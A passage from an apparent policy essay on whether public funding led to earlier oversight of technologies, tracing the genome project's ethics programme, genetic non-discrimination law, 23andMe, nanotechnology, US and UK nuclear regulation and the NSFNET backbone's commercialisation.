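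Andrews also reported the most damaging remark about the programme. She wrote that Watson had told a policy meeting that he had wanted the group to "talk and talk" without achieving anything. He had supposedly added that he wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to lead it. Andrews had fallen out with the centre, and the remark may have been a joke. Watson's conduct suggests that he did want the group to get things done. He insisted on appointing the molecular biologist Jonathan Beckwith, a sceptic about the genome project, urged the group to be "proactive", and even suggested that ELSI's share could rise to 10 percent.

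Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy asked an outside committee to review the arrangement. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee reported in December 1996 that the working group's task was too broad for any single body, and it had serious concerns about the group's resources and independence. It also found that the group's attempts to write health insurance policy fit poorly with agencies whose mission was mapping and sequencing DNA. It recommended keeping the research grants where they were and moving policy to a new advisory committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. The Secretary created an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998 and later replaced it with a broader one, which lasted until 2011.

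Defenders of the ELSI programme have good replies to the charge that it bought off its critics. Independent reviewers chose the grants, as they do for other NIH science, and some grantees wrote sceptically about the genome project itself. Juengst quotes a geneticist who called ELSI the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". The NIH once cancelled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, but this caused a national controversy and the agency had to restore the money. Juengst concedes, however, that the programme effectively ruled out funding work on whether the genome project was worth its cost.

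Langdon Winner, a political theorist, told Congress in 2003 that people who study the ethics of new technology tend to drift towards comfortable questions and that bioethicists "rarely say 'no'". Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014), in *We have never been ELSI researchers*, object that he offered no documentation. They argue that his point is trivial if he meant that some projects were timid, and needed evidence if he meant the whole field. That seems right, but Andrews's complaint was about the working group, which had none of the grantees' protections. The centre's director could dismiss its members at will, and the centre's staff supplied their information. Grantees could criticise freely but had little access to policymakers, while the working group had that access and lasted about seven years.

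### Thirteen years to a statute

ELSI's defenders most often cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or raise premiums, and employers from using it in hiring, firing and other decisions.

The programme's influence is clearest at the beginning. In 1993 *Genetic Information and Health Insurance*, the report of an insurance task force set up by the NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group, recommended that nobody should lose access to health cover because of past, present or future health. The Clinton administration put the recommendations into its health reform bill, which failed. In July 1995 the working group held a workshop on the subject with a breast cancer campaign and representatives of the insurance industry. Later that year *Genetic Discrimination and Health Insurance*, by Hudson, Rothenberg and colleagues,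 called for urgent reform. Its writers included Collins and Andrews, who would fall out a few months later, and Kathy Hudson, who was in charge of policy coordination at Collins's centre. Louise Slaughter, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the first bill that December. She recalled in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (2013) that an article by Collins and others had caught her interest.

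An early, partial success was the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which stopped group health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition. Progress then slowed. The US Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of employers who argued that existing law was sufficient and that a new one would bring frivolous lawsuits. Republican committee chairs in the House blocked the bill, even when more than half of the House's members had sponsored it. The Senate passed versions by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but both died in the House. Democrats won control of both chambers in the 2006 elections, and the House passed the bill by 420 votes to 3 in April 2007. President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008.

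The government moved much faster where it was the employer. In February 2000 President Clinton prohibited genetic discrimination in civilian federal employment by executive order, which covered about 2.8 million workers eight years before Congress protected other workers. He did not need a vote in Congress, just as the NIH had not needed one to impose containment on its grantees in 1976.

ELSI research contributed to the 2008 Act, but a federal act of some kind would probably have come without it, though perhaps later. Dolan and colleagues list the Act among the "concrete policy outcomes" that the research produced. In its guide for applicants, *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, NHGRI says more modestly that the scholarship "contributed momentum", which fits the history better. People in and around the programme gave the bill's sponsor the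 idea and some of the arguments, and the institute went on helping. Galloway (2018) interviewed a geneticist who had worked on the bill in Slaughter's office on a fellowship that the institute co-sponsored. But Wisconsin had restricted health insurers' use of genetic information in 1991, when the programme had barely started, and by 2008 more than 40 states had done something similar. Biotechnology companies such as Genzyme and Affymetrix also wanted the law, and they had a commercial reason to support it, since people who fear losing their jobs or insurance avoid genetic tests.

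It is also doubtful how much credit the set-aside itself deserves. The two agencies paid for the working group's activities from their administrative budgets, while the 5 percent funded grants to scholars. The insurance task force relied heavily on the grantees' research, but officials and advisers had the most to do with the bill, and Congress could have paid for them without reserving a share of the research budget.

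The Act regulates insurers and employers, who use genetic information, but not the technology's developers, such as the laboratories that sequence genomes and the companies that sell tests. It also does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Slaughter explains that people who know they are at high risk could buy large policies just before they need them, which might threaten the insurers' viability. She says her side agreed to leave the question for separate legislation. The Act reaches level 3 as a control on those who use the results, but it came late. About 300 genetic tests were already available in 1995, mostly for rare diseases or research, and Myriad Genetics began selling a test for inherited breast cancer risk in 1996.

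### Genomics with private money

ELSI's early agenda was weakest on business. Hanna found only one grant directly related to the genome project's effect on science itself, $100,000 in 1992 to study links between universities and industry in genetics. A member of the working group told her that they had assumed other staff at the genome centre were dealing with commercial questions. Patents on gene fragments soon became the project's first policy crisis and contributed to Watson's resignation.

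In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer founded Celera, a company that set out to sequence the human genome in three years, ahead of the public project. A publicly funded team and a privately funded one were now doing much the same work in the same country. The public laboratories had agreed to post new stretches of sequence online within a day. Celera sold access to its database, and no rule required it to spend anything on ethics. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

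Celera is a better test than the two synthetic biology centres, and the difference in governance was small. Public funding brought research on social effects and quick release of data, at levels 1 and 2. Neither team needed a licence, and the 2008 Act covers people's genetic information whichever team's methods produced it. The comparison is imperfect because Celera's customers were mostly companies and research institutions, so few members of the public had a direct interest in how it behaved.

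In November 2007, 23andMe, a privately funded Californian start-up, began selling a genetic test by post. Customers sent in saliva and received estimates of their risk for various diseases. In June 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told 23andMe and four other companies that their tests were medical devices and needed its clearance. In November 2013 it ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the kit until the FDA authorised it. The agency was concerned, among other things, that false results on breast cancer genes could lead customers to have unnecessary surgery. The company withdrew its health reports but continued to sell ancestry tests. In 2015 the FDA began to authorise health reports one kind at a time.

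A privately funded product therefore came under level 4 control, which the publicly funded genome project never faced. The FDA's power came from a 1976 law on medical devices, which applies to a product regardless of who funds its development. The agency had this power from the first sale, asserted it less than three years later and enforced it after six. The case is borderline under the five-year rule because control came early if the 2010 letters count, but a year late if only the 2013 order does.

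The FDA reviewed whether the tests were accurate and how customers would understand them, but not what the company could do with the data. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million customers among its assets. The 2008 Act did not prevent a sale because it only limits how insurers and employers may use genetic information, and federal medical privacy rules generally do not cover such companies. More than two dozen states went to court to stop the company from selling the data without customers' consent. In July 2025 a non-profit founded by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe, bought the business for $305 million and promised to follow the company's privacy policies.

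ELSI had put privacy, including who owns and controls genetic information, on its research agenda in 1990. The Department of Energy's programme paid for a model Genetic Privacy Act, which ERPEG credits with directly influencing state bills. Several states have also passed laws on consumer genetic testing since 2021. Good publicly funded research had identified the problem 35 years before millions of people faced it, but Congress, which considered privacy bills from 1996, had passed no general law on genetic privacy when 23andMe failed.

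### Nanotechnology without a fixed share

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave in unusual ways. The US government launched a joint research initiative in 2000, and the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act followed in December 2003. Unlike the 1993 law on the genome centre, the Act reserved no percentage for ethics. It directed agencies to study societal concerns, to integrate that work with the laboratory research as far as possible, and to provide for public discussion through citizens' panels. Winner had recommended such panels in the testimony in which he criticised bioethicists, and had warned Congress against creating a profession of nanotechnology ethicists.

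The National Science Foundation chose Arizona State University for one of two main centres on the subject. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which Guston directed, received about $6 million for its first five years from 2005. It ran scenario workshops and a citizens' forum and worked alongside laboratories, aiming to bring ethics research closer to decisions. Guston and Sarewitz had seen the distance between the two as ELSI's main defect.

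Binding rules came slowly and did not originate in the ethics funding. By 2006 researchers in Washington had counted more than 200 consumer products advertised as using nanotechnology, from sunscreens to stain-resistant trousers. The Environmental Protection Agency began with a voluntary scheme in January 2008, asking companies to report what they made and what they knew about its safety. About 30 took part in the basic scheme in its first year, and only a handful agreed to develop new safety data. The agency treated carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, as new chemicals, so manufacturers had to notify it before starting production. But it treated nanoscale versions of substances already on its list as existing chemicals, so many products avoided that review. In 2017 it required manufacturers of certain nanoscale materials to submit a one-time report on them.

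American nanotechnology therefore had level 1 governance early, a weak form of level 2 in 2008 and a limited form of level 3 about fifteen years after the first consumer products, though nanotubes were controlled more strictly. All the binding measures relied on the 1976 law on toxic substances, which would have applied even if private investors had paid for every laboratory. The centre may have influenced the regulators' thinking, but its mandate was research and engagement, and it could not require manufacturers to disclose anything. No disaster had occurred, and Congress may have passed no special law because legislators saw too little harm to justify one. In that case, modest governance was a reasonable response and a poor test of the centre's influence.

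### Europe and the companies

European governments copied the American idea and changed it. In 1994 the European Union's research programme introduced ELSA, in which the A stands for "aspects", to avoid suggesting that social questions arise only as consequences of finished science. The Netherlands gave ELSA research 5 percent of its national genomics budget. A Dutch centre with €25 million for research, education and communication ran about 50 projects, nearly all in contact with genomics laboratories. Norway, Germany, Austria and Finland also had programmes.

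From about 2013 the European Commission promoted a new label, responsible research and innovation. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), by three Dutch scholars with experience of ELSA, argues that the supposedly new elements, early involvement and dialogue with the public, were already part of ELSA, and that the change was a greater emphasis on markets, jobs and partnerships with companies. René von Schomberg, the Commission official who did most to promote the idea, said that it treated ethics "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle".

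The change brought ethics researchers closer to industry. The Dutch version funded joint projects with private firms in sectors that the government wanted to make more competitive, and the calls for proposals specified which issues researchers should address. Zwart and colleagues feared that scholars would absorb their partners' aims. Evidence that scholars influenced companies is harder to find. Zwart and colleagues analysed the programmes' concepts and did not study how firms behaved, so their work cannot settle whether this happened. The design gives some reason to doubt it, because firms joined to get a grant or a research partner, and a company that developed products with its own money had no need to take part. Horizon Europe, the research programme that began in 2021, did not keep the separate science-and-society programme that had been responsible for the idea.

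European companies did face binding rules on nanomaterials. A 2009 regulation required cosmetics makers to notify the Commission of products containing them and to name them on the label from 2013. Since 2020, the general law on chemicals has also required specific safety information about nanoscale forms. These duties apply to every company that sells in the European market, whether or not it has had contact with ELSA researchers.

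## Did state ownership make nuclear power better governed?

Genome and nanotechnology laboratories took public money but remained in charge of their own work. Nuclear power began under much closer control, because the US government owned the reactors, the fuel and the technical secrets. Nuclear power is therefore the case where public money was most likely to lead to early and strong oversight.

### A monopoly, then a licence

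Manhattan Project physicists built the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium, at the University of Chicago. It started up on 2 December 1942, in the middle of a large city, and no statute governed it. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the laboratory, allowed the experiment without asking the university's president. The Army, which ran the project, imposed rules mainly to keep secrets. *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser's paper on nuclear precedents for governing AI, describes background checks on researchers and strict limits on how much each could learn.

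Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, less than four years after the Chicago experiment. The Act set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Whole categories of information about nuclear technology became secret until officials reviewed and released them. No company could build a nuclear power station. This control is hard to place on the scale from 0 to 4 because everyone outside the Commission faced rules stricter than a licensing requirement, while the Commission itself needed nobody's permission.

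The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly. Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that Congress acted more from fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union than from a need for electricity. The Act let companies own reactors, but a utility had to submit a safety analysis to get a construction permit and, after building the plant, get an operating licence before loading fuel.

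That is level 4, and it came early, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. But the licensing requirement came twelve years after the first reactor, which dates from 1942, and by then the government had been making plutonium in large reactors for a decade. Shippingport did not need a licence, because the Commission owned the reactor and the 1954 Act exempted facilities operated on its behalf. The first licence for a power reactor went to General Electric, for a small plant at Vallecitos in California.

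Nuclear power remained under government oversight when Congress opened it to private companies, because the same law required them to be licensed.

### One agency with two duties

The 1954 Act gave the Commission the jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from it, in addition to its work on weapons. Walker, who was the official historian of the agency that now regulates reactors, considers these jobs in many respects incompatible. He finds that the staff based the first safety rules on the best scientific advice of the time. But promotion seemed more urgent. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the benefits of atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

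Companies were in no hurry to build nuclear plants, which would at first cost more than coal plants and offered little prospect of quick profit. Many Democrats in Congress therefore wanted the government to build them. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore Sr. introduced a bill requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to build six pilot plants. The bill failed narrowly. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, believed that private enterprise would do the job faster, and he now had to show results. The threat of more public building thus gave the Commission, which also regulated the industry, a reason to accommodate private builders.

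The effect was visible the same year. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit. The Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The Commission refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report, and in August it voted three to one to issue a "conditional" construction permit, which required the utilities to settle the safety questions before they could operate the plant. In October 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose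 piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

Insurance was another obstacle. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a severe accident might cost much more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover for victims' claims and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined total. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure somewhat arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover. Congress meant the arrangement to be temporary but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to 2065.

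Anderson also used the bill to improve safety regulation. He added amendments that gave the Advisory Committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The companies needed a government guarantee, so Congress could demand something in return, a benefit of public money that the history of the first reactors does not show. Because Congress put its demands into law, they also applied to utilities that built without a subsidy.

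### Emergency cooling and the split of 1974

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold. Many of the new plants had a capacity of 800 megawatts or more, although nobody had experience operating a plant larger than about 200 megawatts.

If a small reactor lost its cooling water and the fuel melted, engineers expected the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity, but in a large reactor the molten fuel might burn through the floor. The Advisory Committee warned of this danger, and in 1967 a task force accepted that containment might fail. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core if a pipe breaks. The Commission had planned a reactor in Idaho to test such systems,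 but it diverted money from this and other safety research to breeder reactors, which it regarded as a national priority.

In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core only nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The result cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real systems would behave, but it did not show that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways. The Commission tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and published interim safety requirements before its own task force had finished studying the problem. News of the tests got out, and critics called for the eleven operating plants to shut down. The Commission held hearings that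 began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. They led to small but important changes in the rules and did lasting damage to the Commission's reputation.

The dispute over heated water shows the conflict between the Commission's duties more clearly. Power stations discharge heated water that can harm fish, and nuclear plants discharge more of it than coal plants do. The Commission refused to regulate the heat, arguing that the law covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills that would have given it the power, unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would be at a competitive disadvantage. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had little reason to worry about its competition with coal.

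The Commission wanted the nuclear industry to grow, but it also had to keep the public's confidence, and this sometimes made it stricter than most experts thought necessary. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the Commission funded, estimated that the permitted radiation dose could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger from power plants, whose emissions were far below the limits. The Commission nevertheless proposed design objectives in 1971 that would cut permissible emissions about a hundredfold.

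By 1974 both opponents of nuclear power and President Nixon wanted to break up the Commission. The opponents thought its regulators could not be impartial, while Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in January 1975, and research and weapons work went to a separate agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing had therefore existed for twenty years before the United States had a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power. Separation did not guarantee safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core but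 ended without a major release of dangerous radiation.

### The state as its own inspector

The split left the weapons plants without an outside regulator. The NRC could regulate only a few kinds of government facility, such as demonstration reactors that supply the grid and stores for high-level waste. Elsewhere the Department of Energy set the safety rules for its own sites and checked whether its contractors followed them. Private companies operated many of these plants, so a firm such as General Electric could need a licence for a power reactor but not for a much larger one it ran for the government.

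The results at some of these sites were bad. At Hanford in Washington State, which produced most of the plutonium for American weapons, the government left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked. In December 1949 operators there deliberately released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind did not learn of it until the Department of Energy released documents in 1986. The only fatal American reactor accident killed three operators in January 1961 at an Army reactor on the Commission's test site in Idaho. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver, and the contractor, Rockwell International, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Government auditors estimate that the department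 still faces more than $500 billion in clean-up costs.

Self-regulation was not the only cause of these problems. The weapons plants worked under wartime and Cold War pressure, and extracting plutonium produces large volumes of liquid waste that power stations do not. But secrecy and the lack of an outside inspector made the problems easier to hide. Outsiders gained some influence in the 1980s. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the Oak Ridge weapons plant in Tennessee, and in 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for the weapons sites. The board can make recommendations to the Energy Secretary but cannot issue orders.

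The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body that Parliament created in 1954, produced bomb material and developed civil reactors. Its Calder Hall power station was connected to the national grid in 1956, according to the NDA, the agency that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites. In October 1957, a fire in one of the Authority's plutonium reactors at nearby Windscale spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, and the government stopped sales of milk from about 200 square miles. Wikipedia's article *Windscale fire* gives an estimate of about 100 eventual cancer deaths but adds that epidemiological studies point to a lower toll. The committee of inquiry reported to the chairman of the Authority, which ran the reactor, and the committee's full report did not become public until 1988.

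Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959. NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* credits the Windscale fire with bringing it about, while NEI Magazine's *UKAEA's first 50 years* notes that an independent inspectorate was already under discussion and that the fire only hastened it. The law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale at the time of the fire. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, told the House of Lords that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors would need to follow it day by day and be as expert in advanced research as the Authority's own scientists (Hansard, 1958). The government considered this unnecessary and perhaps impracticable. Government departments with reactors were also exempt, because one department did not license another.

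Mills also pointed out that the Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent injury from radioactivity, and that its liability was unlimited, whereas a licensee's was normally capped at £5 million per accident. People harmed by the Authority therefore had a stronger claim to compensation, but that does not replace a licence, whose purpose is to prevent accidents.

His argument about expertise complicates the idea that public development gives a government the knowledge it needs to regulate. Britain's public developer held most of the knowledge, but ministers cited this as a reason not to inspect the developer. The new inspectorate also depended on the Authority. Its first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had worked there, according to Hansard (1959). The law came into force in April 1960, and the 1965 Act that replaced it kept the exemption in its opening provisions,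 *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*. The exemption ended only in 1990. By then the Authority had contaminated the seabed near its Dounreay site in Scotland with particles of nuclear fuel. It pleaded guilty to the release in 2007.

Public ownership alone did not put a site beyond the regulator's reach, as a comparison of operators in the two countries shows.

| Operator | Owner | Did it need a licence from a separate body? |
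|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Edison, Illinois | Private investors | Yes, from the start |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | US government | Yes, for its nuclear power stations |
| Weapons plants such as Hanford | US government | No |
| British electricity boards | British state | Yes, from 1960 |
| UK Atomic Energy Authority | British state | No, until 1990 |

State-owned electricity companies needed licences much as private ones did. In 1958, almost every prospective British licensee was a public body, and Lord Wilmot, speaking for the opposition in the Lords, asked why the government was in such a hurry to license private operators who did not yet exist. The sites without a licence belonged to the organisations that made the weapons or led the research. So knowing only that the state paid for a site was not enough to predict whether outsiders would inspect it. The operator's closeness to the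 centre of the government's own nuclear programme mattered more.

### The money or the bomb?

The early controls of 1946 could have come about because the state had paid for nuclear technology, or because the technology had just destroyed two cities. The history before 1942 suggests that its military use mattered more than its funding. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, before any government had a nuclear programme. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that within months, scientists in at least five countries were discussing its military use with officials, and that Germany banned uranium exports in April 1939. At least one government was therefore trying to control uranium before it had spent much on nuclear technology.

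The physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to stop publishing results that might help to build a weapon, but some refused and he could not make them comply. Soviet physicists then noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and inferred from this that the work had become secret. Physicists in 1939 could not agree to restrain themselves, unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974. Secrecy worked better once the US government employed the physicists.

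X-rays and radium give a rough idea of how governments might have treated a radiation technology with no military use. Doctors and manufacturers developed both largely without state direction, and scientists soon learned that radiation could cause burns, sterility and cancer. But an American committee of professional societies and equipment makers did not recommend a numerical limit on workers' exposure until 1934, almost forty years after the discovery of X-rays. The limit was voluntary, which puts it at level 2. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission used the committee's updated recommendations in its own laboratories and later in binding rules for licensees. The comparison is imperfect because an X-ray machine cannot contaminate a region, and the federal government of the 1930s regulated much less than it did later. Still, it suggests that the danger of radiation was not enough to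 bring early federal control.

It seems very unlikely, then, that Congress would have left a privately invented reactor alone after Hiroshima. The 1946 Act transferred all fissionable material in the country to the Commission, whoever had produced it, and revoked private patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for weapons, with compensation for their owners. Public ownership probably made the takeover easier and quicker, because no companies were running reactors and lobbying to keep them. In 1957 the industry was able to bargain for insurance and a cap on liability, and a company with a dozen reactors in 1946 would have had much more bargaining power.

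The bomb explains secrecy and control of materials better than it explains safety rules for people living near a power station. Those rules came in 1954, when the government needed private companies to build reactors and the public to accept them. Public dread of accidents, one of Parson's reasons for the strict control of reactors, became important after the controversy over fallout from weapons tests in the late 1950s.

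### How long can a regulator stay independent?

The separation that Congress created in 1974 still exists, but it has become much weaker since 2025. The change had some bipartisan support at first, and in 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant draft rules to the White House for review, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC, without giving a cause. The dismissal appeared to conflict with a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had protected the heads of similar agencies.

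The Court overturned that decision on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling as a way to keep officials accountable to the president and, through him, to voters. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the bodies likely to become ordinary executive agencies. The president is already responsible for national energy policy and for the Department of Energy, which promotes reactors. If he can also remove the regulators at will, he has control over both the promotion and the regulation of nuclear power, which Congress separated in 1974.

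The rules are changing too. An executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to revise its regulations comprehensively within the same period. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety against the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy. The administration's case has some merit because, according to the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), only two reactors authorised by the NRC since 1978 have entered commercial service. However, high construction costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged building. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the agency's independence in June 2026 but argued that rising demand for power requires faster licensing, as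 Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*.

The scale of the revision worries some members of Congress. In a letter of 18 September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, counted 27 separate rulemakings (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Murray and Kaptur support more efficient regulation in principle, but they asked the NRC to show how it had assessed the combined effect of the changes on safety.

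Outside expert review is also shrinking. In November 2026 the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would focus on new designs and the most important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman endorsed the change. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission set aside this committee's warning about the Lagoona Beach reactor, and Anderson then secured its place in the licensing process by law. Democrats had objected in July to a House bill that would limit the committee's reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

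The Department of Energy has also gained a larger part in approving private reactors. Another order of May 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a programme under which companies can build test reactors at their own expense with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. A private company that wants to sell electricity commercially still needs an NRC licence. But under a rule completed in October 2026, the NRC can rely directly on an earlier authorisation by the Energy or Defense Department when it reviews a commercial reactor of the same design. Wilkinson (2026) notes in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* that the plan had concerned lawmakers and other organisations. How much less independent these reviews become will depend on how closely NRC staff check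 the Energy Department's work.

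## Why were the publicly funded internet and privately funded social media both lightly regulated?

American defence money paid for the first reactors and the first long-distance computer network. Congress required private companies to get licences when it let them into nuclear power in 1954, but the companies that took over the internet in the 1990s needed no licence and took on few new duties. The social networks that private investors financed a decade later operated under much the same rules as the internet companies, so two technologies with opposite sources of initial funding ended up with similar oversight.

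### A research network with conditions

ARPANET, the Defense Department network that began in 1969, served a fairly small group of researchers. *NSFNET*, the final report of Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, estimates that only about half of the large American research universities had a connection. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened ARPANET's main successor, NSFNET, in 1986 to link its supercomputer centres, and from 1988 Merit ran a faster version with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSFNET was a backbone that joined regional networks, which in turn joined campuses. It connected 217 networks in July 1988 and more than 50,000 by April 1995.

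The NSF attached an acceptable use policy to the backbone. Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, circulated the February 1992 version to a mailing list. That version reserved the backbone for "open research and education" and let in the research arms of companies only when they took part in open scholarly communication. It banned "advertising of any kind" and most for-profit activity, including ticket sales for campus sports events. According to Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, the legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's legal department.

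This policy was a funding condition, at level 2 on the scale, and it had the same limit as the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA. It covered only traffic on the NSF's backbone, so a company with its own lines could carry whatever it liked. The NSF expected the connecting networks to write their own policies. The NIH wanted to contain a hazard, while the NSF wanted to keep subsidised capacity for scholars and avoid undercutting commercial carriers. The NSF's policy governed the subsidy more than the technology, although it did keep advertising and most trade off the country's main network for several years.

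Public money covered less than half of the backbone's cost, but it was enough to let the NSF set the rules, at least while no other backbone could replace this one. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin 1990), the report of a Harvard workshop, states that the agency contributed less than $3 million of the annual cost of about $10 million. The State of Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and MCI covered the rest with services.

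### How the condition lapsed

Officials planned from early on for industry to take over the network. In a federal programme plan of May 1989, which Kahin quotes, they wrote that industry would "supplant the government in supplying these network services". The NSF also understood that closing its backbone to commerce would encourage companies to build their own. Several did, and they connected their networks through the Commercial Internet Exchange, which let customers trade without using the NSF's backbone. The NSF's restriction on commercial use therefore helped to create a private internet that it did not cover.

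The restriction on commercial traffic was also getting harder to enforce on the publicly funded network. The regional networks wanted business customers to help pay their costs, and a Merit manager asked whether she would have to build a second network in Michigan if Ford wanted to connect. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, Advanced Network & Services, to run the backbone. Stephen Wolff, who headed the NSF's networking division, agreed in writing that it could attach commercial users, but neither the NSF nor the partners announced this. Commercial and academic traffic then ran over the same equipment, though the two networks were nominally separate. Competitors protested, Congress held hearings in 1992, and the NSF's inspector general found several problems with how the agency had managed the network.

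In October 1992 Congress passed the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act*, which was mostly about training technicians at two-year colleges. A single paragraph in its fourth section allowed the NSF to support networks used substantially for other purposes, provided that the extra use tended to make them better for research and education. By the end of the year the NSF had loosened its policy to allow commercial traffic that benefited scholars even indirectly. On 30 April 1995 it shut down the backbone, and the regional networks bought their connections from commercial carriers, which left no public service for the policy to govern.

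The government could have put something in its place, as it had when it opened nuclear power to business. It did not, partly because nobody with the authority to regulate was in charge. Technics History's *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020) describes an agency making decisions "on the fly" between 1988 and 1993 because Congress could not keep up with the network's growth. The NSF exists to support science, and it presumably saw little reason to write consumer protection rules for an industry it was about to leave. It published a draft of its plans in 1992, and Kesan and Shah report that the 240 pages of comments came from industry groups, which mostly worried that a few firms would get all the work.

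There was also very little disagreement. Both parties favoured deregulating telecommunications. Kesan and Shah found that the closest thing to opposition was Senator Daniel Inouye's proposal to reserve a share of network capacity for non-commercial use, which almost everyone attacked.

### The rules of 1996 to 1998

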